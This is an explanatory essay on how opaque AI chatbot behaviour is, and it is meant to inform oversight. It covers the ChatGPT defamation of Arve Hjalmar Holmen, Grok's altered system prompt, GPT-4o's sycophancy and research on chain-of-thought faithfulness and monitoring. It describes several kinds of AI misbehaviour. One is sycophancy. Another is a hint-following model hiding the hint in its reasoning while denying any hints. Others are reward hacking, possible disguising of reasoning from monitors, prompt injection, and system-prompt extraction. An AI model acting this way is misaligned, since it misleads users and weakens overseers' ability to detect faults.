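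The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is unclear how ChatGPT arrived at this mixture. The correct details suggest that the model had some text about him, perhaps from its training data or an earlier conversation, although it could have guessed some of them. The murder claims may have come from news reports about somebody else, or from no particular text, if the model continued a story about a Norwegian father the way many crime reports continue.

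Outsiders cannot search the training data to find out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found in 2025 that training data remained opaque and that OpenAI earned no points for basic information about its models. Even full access might not settle the question, because no document would contain the murders if the model made them up.

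The uncertainty matters because the possible causes need different fixes. If the training text linked another man's crimes to Holmen's name, OpenAI could correct that text before training the next model. If the model generally tends to invent biographies of people it has little information about, there is no false record to delete, and OpenAI would have to train the model to respond that it lacks the information. In an earlier case, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it in answers to certain prompts.

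After Holmen's conversation, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to search the internet when someone asks about a person, and it stopped repeating the murder story. noyb, a party to the dispute, objects that the false information may still be inside the model. noyb is assuming that the model stored the story, and Holmen cannot check whether it did or whether the story is still there. He knows only that the answer has changed, and he has no assurance that it will stay changed when the search finds nothing about him.

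### The output does not show which text the model followed

In ordinary software, programmers can keep commands and data separate. A bank's database stores a customer's name without running it as a command, and its log records which commands it ran. A language model has no such separation. Providers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this learned tendency can fail, and when it does, the reply doesn't record which sentence the model followed.

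A successful prompt injection can look like normal service. If a planted sentence leads the model to tell customers that the bank no longer refunds fees, the reply is polite, relevant and plausible. It triggers no alarm because a bank's chatbot refuses refunds every day.

Suppose an employee later finds the planted sentence in a document. The bank still does not know whether the sentence caused this customer's refusal, because the model may have ignored it. The bank can tell from its logs that the search fetched the document in, say, 4,000 conversations, but not how many times the model acted on the sentence. It has to treat all 4,000 customers as possible victims or rerun their conversations with and without the document. If the text came from an outside web page and the bank logged only the address, the page's owner may have removed the sentence by then.

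Deployers can learn little from other people's incidents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a review of 30 AI agents, including chat and browser agents. Known security incidents or concerns had been published for only five of them, and 23 had no data from third-party tests.

A model can also follow the wrong text without any attacker. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages on the social network X, where it replies to users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said that an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user had led Grok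 to prioritize earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly.

If that explanation is right, two of the four causes worked together. The instruction did no harm in a friendly thread, and a hateful post would have done less harm without it. Someone who inspected only the system prompt or only the posts could easily have found nothing wrong.

### Two changes of 2025 that reached every user

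In the refund case, the bank can check its chatbot's answers against its own policy. Users of a general chatbot such as Grok or ChatGPT have nothing similar to check against. When the company changes the chatbot, the answers change for everyone at once, and users can only compare the answers they received with each other's.

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about a baseball player's performance or a picture of a dog received long replies about the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives a timeline. A single user might have taken such a reply for a random error. The pattern became visible when *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented it and other journalists confirmed it.

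Two days later xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to tighten its reviews, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

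xAI did not name the person responsible for the change or release its text. The wording that circulated came from Grok itself, an unreliable source because it can hallucinate about its own instructions. On 15 May Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might have been a side effect of the same change, since the reported instructions told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts. xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected, which anyone with the actual text could have tested in an afternoon.

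Publishing prompts is still an improvement, but few companies do it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts of their main chatbots in November 2025. The other six included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic publishes prompts only for its own website and mobile apps, and leaves out some tool descriptions.

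Users can learn only a limited amount from xAI's published prompts, because the prompt is only part of what shapes an answer. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The company may have adjusted the weights or some other control, neither of which appears in a prompt file.

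Readers of the published prompts also have to trust that they are complete. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence was missing from the history of published prompts. He attributed the omission to xAI's practice of updating the files by hand and suggested automating the updates. By about the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the collection, listed the latest change as six months old. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had left its prompts unchanged during that time or had stopped publishing the changes.

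The change to ChatGPT in April 2025 had a different kind of cause. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. It flattered them, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

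A flattering answer is hard to recognise as a fault. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and hears that it is a brave idea may think the idea is good. To notice the flattery, they would have to know how the previous version of the chatbot would have answered.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. On 2 May it published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), who had called the first statement thin, compared the second to a good report on a technical outage.

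OpenAI explained that it trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

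OpenAI's tests had not detected the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results.

OpenAI could explain the harm only tentatively, even though it had all the model's weights, reward signals and training data. It called its account an early assessment and wrote that each of several changes, harmless when tested alone, "may have played a part". The model was thus partly opaque even to the company that built it. OpenAI could still stop the harm without a full explanation because it had kept the old model and could go back to it.

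Outsiders had much less information. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure, so those differences may have been part of the fix rather than the cause. OpenAI traced the behaviour mainly to training.

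Published prompts would therefore have helped users far more in the Grok case than in the GPT-4o case. The altered line in Grok's prompt would have explained its answers, but GPT-4o users needed to know that a new version existed, what OpenAI had changed in the model's training, and what the company's testers had noticed.

### Similar cases in 2026

Companies have since published more detailed accounts of such faults, and the accounts show how long a diagnosis can take even with full access. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes:

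- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. It removed the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

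The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated internal experiments partly hid the bug. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

All three changes were to settings, code and instructions that engineers can read line by line, not to the model's weights, yet finding them still took weeks. A bank's customer service chatbot does a different job from a programming assistant but has the same kinds of parts around its model. A bank that rents its model would also have to find out whether a fault lay in its own parts or the provider's.

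Training did cause a more comical fault. From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, but a single "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless. Months later, analysts noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word appeared about 80 times as often per response as elsewhere.

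A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures. OpenAI had applied the signal only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other answers, partly because the company reused the model's outputs as training material. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, and it had to add an instruction to its programming tool Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

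Bias could arise in the same way. A reward intended for one group of conversations could make the model slightly colder in other conversations towards people who write in dialect. Mentions of goblins were easy to find because a computer can count a word and employees thought them funny enough to report. A colder tone would be harder to find because there is no single word to count, and the people who receive it have no other replies to compare it with.

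Other changes have remained unexplained, at least to users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes a journalist's surprise in August 2026 when ChatGPT swore at him unprompted about a television character. He checked with colleagues and found two Reddit threads about the same thing. Users can do little more than that to investigate a change themselves.

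In the same month, Grok sent some users paragraphs of unconnected words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to the company a statement that this was a "rare temporary generation glitch" and that all services were fully operational. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) reports that the statement came from Grok's account on X in reply to a complaint, and doubts that a chatbot can explain its own malfunction. The account publishes both company statements and the chatbot's automatic replies, so readers could not be sure whether an engineer had investigated the fault or the model had made up a plausible explanation. Similar confusion arose a year earlier, when X briefly suspended the account. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok gave users conflicting reasons for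 the suspension and that no official explanation appeared.

### When openness does harm

More disclosure could help in all these cases, but it can also weaken security. A bank's system prompt may describe which requests the chatbot must pass to the fraud team and which words its filter looks for. Criminals who read it would know what to avoid. A detailed report on a security flaw helps other banks fix it but also helps attackers exploit it at banks that have not yet fixed it.

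Transparency can also conflict with privacy. To show a customer exactly why she got an answer, the bank might have to reveal documents that mention other people. In Holmen's case, if the murder story came from reports about another man, a complete explanation would tell Holmen about that man. The conversations that would reveal bias are full of names, illnesses and debts, so the bank cannot simply give them to outside researchers.

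Providers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. One company's model is better than another's partly because of how the company chose and weighted its reward signals, and a competitor could copy those choices if they were published.

The drawbacks of disclosure are easy to exaggerate, especially for system prompts. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs and still run two of the best-known chatbots. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote in a since-deleted post that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Hidden prompts also leak. If Pliny the Liberator did extract OpenAI's, then secrecy hid the prompt from ordinary users but not from the people it was supposed to stop. A bank is safer if it assumes that attackers will read its prompt and keeps its fraud rules in separate software, where the model cannot reveal them.

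Some information also stops being dangerous to publish. Once xAI had removed the unauthorised lines from Grok's prompt, publishing them would have given attackers little and let others check whether those lines had caused the Holocaust answers. OpenAI described its reward signals in enough detail for readers to understand the GPT-4o failure, without revealing the training data or the exact weighting.

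Where the danger is real, the usual reply is that different people can receive different information. The customer needs the reason for the refusal, the passage it relies on and an employee who can overturn it, but not the fraud rules. The bank needs to know when the provider changes the model and what weaknesses the provider has found, but not exactly how the model was trained. A supervisor or an auditor bound by confidentiality can see more than either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already works partly on this principle. In a measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code agree to include the system prompt in the "Model Report" they send to the EU's AI Office, but they can still keep the prompt from the public.

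This arrangement resolves most of the conflict between openness and security, but it gives the least information to the person who received the answer. She has to trust that somebody with more access will look, be able to understand what they find, and tell her if it concerns her. The supervisor depends on the company to hand over complete records, and the sentence missing from xAI's published prompts is a reason to check such records against the running system.

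## The reasons a chatbot gives for its own answers

The customer can ask the chatbot why it refused her instead of waiting for a supervisor to look into it. Within seconds it replies that her card agreement excludes late-payment fees. This kind of explanation is the easiest to provide, because the bank needs no access to the model's weights and no extra staff. The customer also gets a reason in ordinary English.

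Many people believe the reasons a chatbot gives for its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine thought its responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the responses went step by step and others because they cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

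### Reasons written after and before the answer

When a customer asks a bank's chatbot why it refused a refund, the model has no log of its earlier computation and answers by continuing the conversation. Its reply is a post hoc explanation, most likely the sort of reason that bank employees usually give.

Even the reasoning that the model wrote before it refused may be gone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, shows a conversation in which each turn's inputs and outputs carry over to the next turn but its reasoning does not. If the bank's output filter replaced the model's draft with a stock refusal, the model may give reasons for a refusal it did not write.

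A chain of thought is more plausible as an explanation than a reason given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so if the reasoning contains "the agreement allows refunds after a hospital stay", a refusal becomes less likely. But the answer also depends directly on the system prompt, the documents and the customer's message, and details in these can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The model may also be likely to give a particular answer before it writes any reasoning, and then write an argument for that answer. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* credits Emmons and colleagues with the term "CoT-as-a-rationalization" for this, where CoT stands for chain of thought.

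Both kinds of text tend to sound right because of how providers train the models. A model learns from an enormous amount of writing in which people justify their decisions, and its provider then trains it further to give responses that people like. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) suspect that this further training makes post hoc explanations so persuasive. Neither stage requires an explanation to match the cause of the answer. Researchers who inspect models' internal activity have found a model describing one method of calculation while using another.

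### The hint test

Researchers usually cannot look up the true cause of an answer, so they plant one and check whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
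3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

F = (changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed)

Suppose a tester tries this with 500 questions and the hint changes 200 answers. If the explanation mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, F is 60/200, or 30%. In the other 140, the explanation left out something that changed the answer. The remaining 300 questions do not count because there is no sign that the hint had any effect.

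A bank could run a similar test on its own chatbot. It could add "Your colleague told me you never refund this fee" to messages from eligible customers and keep the conversations in which the chatbot's answer changed from a refund to a refusal. It would then ask the chatbot why it refused and count the replies that mention the colleague.

A tester learns more from a low rate of mentioning the hint than from a high one. An explanation that omits a decisive hint is incomplete, but one that mentions it may still be wrong about everything else. For example, the model might write that it used the professor's opinion only to confirm its own calculation, when it had based its answer on the opinion alone. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models can appear faithful and still leave out key factors that a task requires.

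A model that draws its tokens at random sometimes changes its answer without any hint, so a chance change can also look like an effect of the hint in this test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI accounts for this by running each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the model picks the hinted option 18 times with the hint and 6 times without it, the effect is 18/30 − 6/30, or 40 percentage points. About 12 of the 18 answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which 12. Young reduced the problem by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

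Planted hints also differ from the influences that matter to a bank. A model may readily mention a professor's opinion in its reasoning but never mention a customer's dialect. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make the model look harder at option C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then decide the answer.

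### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer credited to an authority. The models' answers changed, but their chains of thought did not mention these features.

Providers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested two of these models on multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out these hints were longer than those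 that mentioned them, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

Anthropic also trained the model further, rewarding only its final answers. This made the reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When a model was trained to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint while writing "I don't see any hints in this question".

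In March 2026 Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. On average 69.7% did, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more likely than smaller ones to acknowledge the hint.

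Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Its average was 82.6%. The two methods differed much more on some types of hint:

| Hint | What the tester tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
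| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag beside the question lists this option as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Somebody got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target option into first place, changed too few answers to allow a comparison. The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the phrase search accepts any mention of it. If a chain of thought mentions the opinion but then argues separately for the same option, the phrase search accepts it, but Claude Sonnet 4 may classify the reasoning as independent of the opinion.

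The wording of the hints may matter as much as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the 39% it scored in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A bank that reads "75% faithful" in a vendor's brochure would need to know which hints the vendor used and who judged the results. Even at 75%, the model's reasoning fails to mention the hint in one of every four answers that the hint changed.

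Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final reply matters most to the customer. Using a simple keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also reports that the reasoning and answers of models with public weights diverge.

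Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt was to select one option, so the models had little reason to list their influences in the reply. Either way, someone who reads only the reply usually does not learn about the hint.

None of the 12 models Young studied powers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so these rates cannot be assumed to apply to the most popular chatbots.

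### Why the reasoning can still be useful evidence

The hint test examines chains of thought on tasks where the model hardly needs them, because it can copy option C without working anything out. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. If a harder task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of such steps must pass through the written reasoning, which serves as the model's working memory.

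If a customer asks how much interest she has paid over 18 months in which the rate changed three times, the model will probably have to write out the balances along the way, and an employee can check them. Refusing a £12 refund takes no such calculation, so the argument gives the bank little assurance about that answer. The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, although current models mostly write reasoning that people can follow.

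OpenAI therefore aims for monitorability, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Guan and colleagues define it as whether a reader of the reasoning can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. Incomplete reasoning can meet this requirement. If a model skips the step "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI already uses software that reads chains of thought to catch misbehaviour in its models, and it publishes monitorability results for models up to GPT-5.4.

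In a deployed chatbot's reasoning, such a monitor might find the sentence "This page tells me to say that refunds have ended, so I will say that". The bank would then have a strong lead on a prompt injection, even if the reasoning left out other influences. But the absence of such a sentence would not prove that nobody had tampered with the documents.

In Young's results, chains of thought mentioned stolen answer keys more often than a professor's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. A monitor may therefore be better at catching forbidden shortcuts than at catching the kind of flattery ChatGPT showed in April 2025.

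Training can make chains of thought less useful. If a provider rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its answers. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to publish monitorability tests and, where possible, to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

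OpenAI has a policy against grading models' reasoning during training, but it accidentally did so with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor through their reasoning. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, largely accepts this finding and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

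Even without such accidents, the evidence may weaken. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that other training methods, new data or larger models could reduce monitorability. OpenAI adds that future models might learn to disguise their reasoning when they know somebody is monitoring it.

### What users see of the reasoning

In 2026 most users of the leading chatbots do not see the model's actual reasoning. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. But DeepSeek R1 makes its full chain of thought available.

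A deployer that rents a model does not get the original text either. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's newer models return the summary only if the developer asks for it, and OpenAI also provides a summary only on request. A bank's customer therefore sees a summary of the reasoning only if the bank has requested it and chosen to display it.

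Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

Anthropic says that showing summaries instead of the raw reasoning prevents misuse. A competitor could, for example, train its own model on the raw reasoning. Leaving out the summary too mainly makes the reply appear sooner. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, introduced in 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the reasoning available for monitoring. It wanted the model to reason freely, without being trained to follow company policy in its reasoning, and did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

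The last of these reasons has merit. A provider that shows raw reasoning to millions of people will want it to be polite and inoffensive, and training it to be so could make it less informative. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore preserves it as evidence for the provider's own monitors, but also withholds it from the customer and the bank.

A bank that runs a model with public weights can read all the text the model generates, including its raw reasoning. OpenAI tells deployers of its gpt-oss models not to show this reasoning to users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's instructions (*How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, 2025). The bank can still log the reasoning and consult it when a customer complains.

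Asking a chatbot for its hidden reasoning may not work. On several recent Claude models, asking the model to include its internal reasoning in the reply can lead to a refusal, which Anthropic's system labels "reasoning_extraction". A customer who asks why she cannot have a refund would normally still get an answer, but it would be a post hoc explanation.

Summarizing the reasoning can also lose information. If the reasoning contains one sentence about the planted text and forty about the card agreement, the model that writes the summary may leave out the one the bank needs.

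### How explanations affect the people who read them

An unfaithful explanation would do less harm if people could tell when the answer was wrong. After watching the 16 ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which gave four right answers and four wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question Theta gave just an answer, or added an explanation, links to sources, or both. The participants agreed with it this often:

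| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the explanations came without sources, participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. Explanations also made participants less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was right, 71.4% wanted to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28.2% when it added an explanation.

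The explanations for the wrong answers were post hoc by design, because the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. Its arguments convinced people despite having played no part in choosing the answer.

The table does not show that explanations are bad for users on average. Theta was wrong half the time, and a bank would be unlikely to keep a chatbot that inaccurate. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, about 65% would end up with the correct answer after seeing only the chatbot's answer, and about 75% after also seeing an explanation. Most customers would benefit, but the few who received a wrong answer would be slightly less likely to reject it.

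When answers came with sources, people agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. All the links were real and relevant, which is not always true of a chatbot's citations, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had sources but did not open any. More careful participants may have clicked more, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

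Contradictions in the explanations also helped people notice wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Since only three questions had contradictory explanations, some of the difference may be due to the questions. The result also suggests that a provider could make errors harder to notice if it made its chatbot's explanations more coherent without making its answers more accurate.

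Palod and colleagues tested chains of thought, which Kim and colleagues did not. In their study, 125 school leavers judged a model's answers, half of which were wrong, to difficult entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

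The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of correct answers, against 60.4% for those who saw only the answer, but the two groups accepted wrong answers almost equally often (54% and 54.2%). Acceptance of wrong answers was 58% with the argument in favour and 46.9% with the two-sided version. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, differences of four or seven points could easily be chance.

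In 83% of cases, the participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the full reasoning. But DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards.

Other studies also find that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they mistook correct reasoning for flawed reasoning more often, and they often reported high trust but little willingness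 to check. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, while those who saw only its answer got 48.5% right. The model alone scored 60%. Participants who saw the explanation also corrected the model's wrong answers more often than any other group, though still less than half the time.

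The kind of question probably explains much of the difference between this result and Kim's. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Theta's users could not check the population of Brazil without opening a link. By the same logic, a bank customer given the reason "your card agreement excludes late-payment fees" needs to see the relevant clause beside it, or the reason will only persuade her without helping her judge the answer.

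People may use such evidence when it is easy to reach. In an experiment in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants checked a model's verdicts on factual claims and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Most participants (64%) opened both passages every time, and only three opened none. Explanations did not make these participants rely too heavily on the model, and they often used the passages to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

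## Source citations and retrieved documents

Suppose the bank's chatbot links its statement that "your card agreement excludes late-payment fees" to the agreement itself. The customer can then look for the exclusion and complain if it isn't there. This helps only if the link leads to the right passage and she follows it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most people may not follow it.

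### How sources get into an answer

A chatbot that cites sources usually starts by retrieving documents from internal files or the web. A search of a bank's files may miss the card agreement because the customer wrote "late fee" and the agreement calls it a "default charge". A web search may also return a page that matches the query well but is unreliable. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes one such failure.

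The software has usually cut long documents into short pieces, often of about 100 tokens, and it passes only the few that score best to the model. If a rule against refunds is in one piece and its exception for hospital stays is in the next, the model may receive the rule without the exception.

The software then inserts the passages into the model's input, typically numbered. If it leaves out the documents' dates, the model cannot distinguish last year's agreement from this year's. When the model writes the answer, it can misread a passage, combine two that concern different cards, or ignore them all and answer from its weights.

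Some systems have the model write a citation marker such as "[2]" as it produces each sentence. Others finish the answer first and then look for documents that seem to support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call citations added after the answer unfaithful by design. A chatbot without search has to produce references from its weights, and early versions of ChatGPT often invented titles, authors and links.

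Research assistants, which write long reports, repeat these steps over many searches and often divide them among several models, called agents. A reader of the finished report can see a wrong citation but not which agent introduced it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a paper from August 2026, proposes a way to find out. It samples sentences from the output of every agent in three open-source systems and calculates a mistake rate for each agent. The method requires access to the intermediate text, which users of commercial products rarely have.

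### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well a system cites. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement:

recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (all statements that need support)

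precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

Every statement about the world needs support, even an obvious one. A question such as "Would you like to know more?" does not.

Suppose the chatbot answers a question about late fees in five sentences with six citations:

| Sentence | Citations | Supporting citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late-payment fee is £12. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
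| You can ask for a refund within 60 days. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| We usually decide within five working days. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| We refund only one fee a year. | 2 | 0 | No |
| A late payment never affects your credit record. | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%.

A system could reach high recall but very low precision by citing every page on the web after each sentence, or high precision but low recall by citing a source for only its best-supported fact. If two citations each support half of a sentence and together support all of it, both count towards precision.

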